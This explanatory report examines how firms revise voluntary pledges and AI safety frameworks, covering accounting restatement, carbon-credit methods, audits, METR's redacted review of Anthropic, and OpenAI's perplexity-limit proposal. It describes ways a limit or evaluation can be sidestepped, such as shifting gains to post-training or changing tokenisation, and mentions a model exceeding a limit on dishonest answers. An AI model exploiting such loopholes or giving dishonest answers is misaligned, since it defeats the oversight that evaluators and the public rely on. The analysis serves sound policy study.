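The Deal may therefore have prompted between about a quarter and almost two-thirds of the 312 actions. Its effect on salt looks much smaller. Nearly half the signatories to the salt pledge planned to change their recipes, but the researchers judged that the Deal had prompted none of them to do so. This is probably because an earlier government programme had combined publicity with voluntary agreements on salt since the early 2000s, and average salt intake fell by 16%. The food industry's salt cuts were partly real, but companies that listed them under the Deal were mostly reporting the effects of the earlier agreements.

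The ratings are judgements based on companies' written plans rather than measurements of what the companies did. Knai and colleagues took the plans at face value, which probably made the Deal look more effective than it was. But companies had little guidance on how to write the plans and might have left out some actions the Deal had prompted, though the researchers thought this was unlikely.

Evaluators had even less evidence when they tried to check progress under the Public Health Responsibility Deal. Reports were missing or vague, and the Department of Health told them that organisations' 2014 reports had overwritten those for 2013. Without the earlier figures, nobody can restate the earlier results. Household purchases offered an independent measure, and the calories that British households bought for consumption at home rose by nearly 12% between 2006 and 2014. But that period began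 five years before the Deal, and the figure doesn't separate signatories' products from everyone else's, so it can't show that the pledges failed.

The same research group also studied the Deal's alcohol pledges and thought them unlikely to reduce drinking, according to LSHTM's *Public Health Responsibility Deal unlikely to be an effective response*. Lead author Cécile Knai said effective voluntary agreements need measurable targets that go beyond what firms would do anyway, and penalties for firms that miss them.

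### How financial accounting handles a change of rules

A company can raise its reported profit by changing how it counts revenue or costs. Financial accounting has long had to deal with this problem, and does so partly by dividing responsibilities among separate bodies. In the United States, the non-profit Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees the board. A company that switches from one permitted accounting policy to another must normally recalculate the earlier years' figures that it publishes alongside the new ones. An outside auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow the standards.

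Suppose a company reported a profit of $100 million last year and $120 million this year, after switching to an accounting policy that adds $15 million. If the new policy would have added $14 million last year, the company must restate that year's profit as $114 million. Readers then see growth of about 5% instead of 20%.

This rule doesn't cover changes in estimates. If a firm decides its machines will last ten years instead of five, it writes them off more slowly and reports higher profits, without revising its earlier figures. AI safety frameworks rely on estimates throughout, such as how much harm a model might add, so a restatement rule copied directly from accounting would miss many important changes.

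Outside standards and auditors have also failed. Enron, an American energy company, kept debts out of its accounts by using partnerships it treated as independent, much like the half-owned companies in McBarnet's British example. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts while earning large consulting fees from Enron. In November 2001, weeks before it went bankrupt, Enron restated several years of results, cutting its reported profits by more than half a billion dollars.

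Standard-setters can also give way to pressure. In the mid-1990s, FASB dropped a plan to make companies count employees' share options as an expense after companies and members of Congress objected. It did not impose the requirement until 2004.

Enron had to publish corrected figures, which showed investors how much of its reported profit had never existed. A company that redefines a voluntary pledge usually has no such duty. The GHG Protocol's rule on recalculating base years comes closest to imposing one, but each company decides how large a change must be before the rule applies.

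### Four questions about a revision

The cases in the earlier sections suggest four questions for judging whether a firm revised a pledge for good reasons. These questions are proposed here and are not an established test.

1. Did the firm make the revision before it knew the result?
2. Which way did the revision move the result?
3. Did anyone publish the result under the old definition?
4. Who approved the revision?

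The table applies these checks to Verra's new method for forest protection credits and to how Google's September 2025 revision of its safety framework affected the assessment of chemical and biological risks.

| Question | Verra's forest method | Google's safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result? | Mostly. Verra published the method before the risk maps were ready. But some developers can look at their map and still issue one more batch of credits under the old rules. | Partly. Google revised the framework two months before it published results for Gemini 3 Pro, but after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert level. |
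| Which way? | Against the sellers. Calyx Global expected 15 projects in Brazil to receive about 40% fewer credits on average. | Apparently in Google's favour. Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the alert level, although it did at least as well as Deep Think on two biology tests. |
| Old result published? | Yes, in effect, because Calyx Global compared the new baselines with the old ones. | No. Google did not publish results for both models under the same rules. |
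| Who approved it? | Verra, which earns fees when it issues credits. | Google. |

The second and third questions distinguish the two organisations, but the fourth doesn't, because both approved their own revisions. Verra's change cost its customers money, and an outside firm estimated how much. Google's change may have been just as justified, but readers have to rely on Google's own account of it.

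A new definition can pass these checks and still be wrong. Verra's new baselines, for example, may still be too high. A firm whose definition fails may have acted in good faith, since firms often discover that a test is flawed only when they see a result that makes no sense.

### Audits of AI safety frameworks

Some American states want outsiders to check AI companies' compliance. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California's approach includes a registry of auditors. A registry can help exclude unqualified auditors, but it may not make the registered ones independent. Carbon credit programmes also used accredited auditors, and the firm that dominated one of them, Joint Implementation, approved far more implausible claims than its rivals. If AI companies choose and pay their auditors, lenient ones could win more business in the same way.

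Gallagher raises a more basic objection, that an audit means little if the standard requires little. She expects an auditor would find that Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the document was easy to comply with. This is a good argument against relying on audits alone, but they can still help. An auditor with access to xAI's test results could have objected before the company released a model that exceeded its week-old limit on dishonest answers. An auditor could also have forced OpenAI to settle what "in conjunction with" meant before it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

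Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argues that one strength of California's SB 53 is that it doesn't specify what a framework must contain, although specifying this would be the obvious remedy. He says the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead. Companies expected to revise their early capability thresholds substantially, which supports his argument. If a legislature had fixed those thresholds in 2024, companies would probably have had to keep running tests that later models passed easily.

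Gallagher accepts that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but thinks the companies shouldn't either. She points to FASB, and to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders. They propose that the government choose the outcomes it wants and that government-licensed private bodies compete to work out how to achieve them. Competition might produce better methods, but it could also reward leniency, as it can among carbon credit programmes. The government would therefore have to watch the licensed bodies closely.

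Part of this disagreement goes away if the law regulates how companies change their thresholds rather than the thresholds themselves. A company could still set and revise its own thresholds, as long as it assessed its next model under both the old and new rules and published both results. Legislators wouldn't need to know where a threshold belongs. Companies would have to pay for some extra testing, and an old test that every new model passes would add little. But Google has already shown that this is possible by reporting Gemini 3 Pro's scores on both its old and new hacking challenges.

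State audit laws may not survive either. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws and proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification in their place.

### What an outside evaluator found at Anthropic

An evaluator who works inside a company can see evidence that never appears in a published report. Anthropic has promised to admit embedded evaluators from outside organisations. The best indication so far of what these evaluators might achieve is a separate project by METR, which ran from mid-August to late October 2026 and studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR interviewed employees and saw internal data, including test scores for unreleased models.

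Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was a speed-up just below a factor of two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

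The public wording was therefore defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was and how unsure Anthropic was about it. METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

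Readers can't check most of this for themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The report also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different view.

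Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is serious, since faster progress elsewhere would add to the risk METR was studying. But a company could also give the same reason to hide embarrassing evidence, and only the evaluator would know.

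METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, which removes one source of pressure. But it depends on AI companies for free access to their models, and Anthropic invited it to take part. An evaluator who expects to need another invitation may hesitate to publish a damaging conclusion, though METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the threshold suggests this didn't stop it here.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

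Companies that each choose their own tests can't easily agree on a common limit. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that they use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens:

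$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Lower scores mean better predictions. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the correct token, and a score of 0.76 to about 47%.

OpenAI published its own scores, measured on company code it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Pachocki wrote that models began to solve open mathematics problems at about 0.76, and that he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor models. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations, Anews reports.

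The proposal has an advantage over most capability tests. OpenAI scored several generations of models on the same text, so the series holds its definition fixed, and a company could score an old model again if it changed the text. But Pachocki lists four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* sets out:

- Developers train and test their models on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.
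- Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress made after the first stage of training (pretraining), especially from models that reason step by step before answering.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, smaller improvements will correspond to larger gains in ability.

The third weakness is probably the most serious for a safety limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the improvement between them came from later training and reasoning, and a limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed that improvement. A company at such a limit could stay within it by working on later training and reasoning instead, much as cigarette makers designed their products for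 the smoking machine.

The choice of tokens creates another loophole. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800. One divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.8. The other divides it into 800 longer tokens, so its loss per token is 1.0. If a model crosses the limit when its loss per token falls below 0.9, only the first has crossed it. Measuring loss per character would close this loophole, but not the one for later training.

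Pachocki hasn't proposed a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The proposal also doesn't specify the monitoring milestone or who would verify that a company had reached it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Compliance would be difficult to verify even with an agreed limit. Outsiders can't check a company's score if the test text is secret, but a company could train on the text if it is public. An independent body could hold the text and run the test itself, but it would need access to unreleased models.
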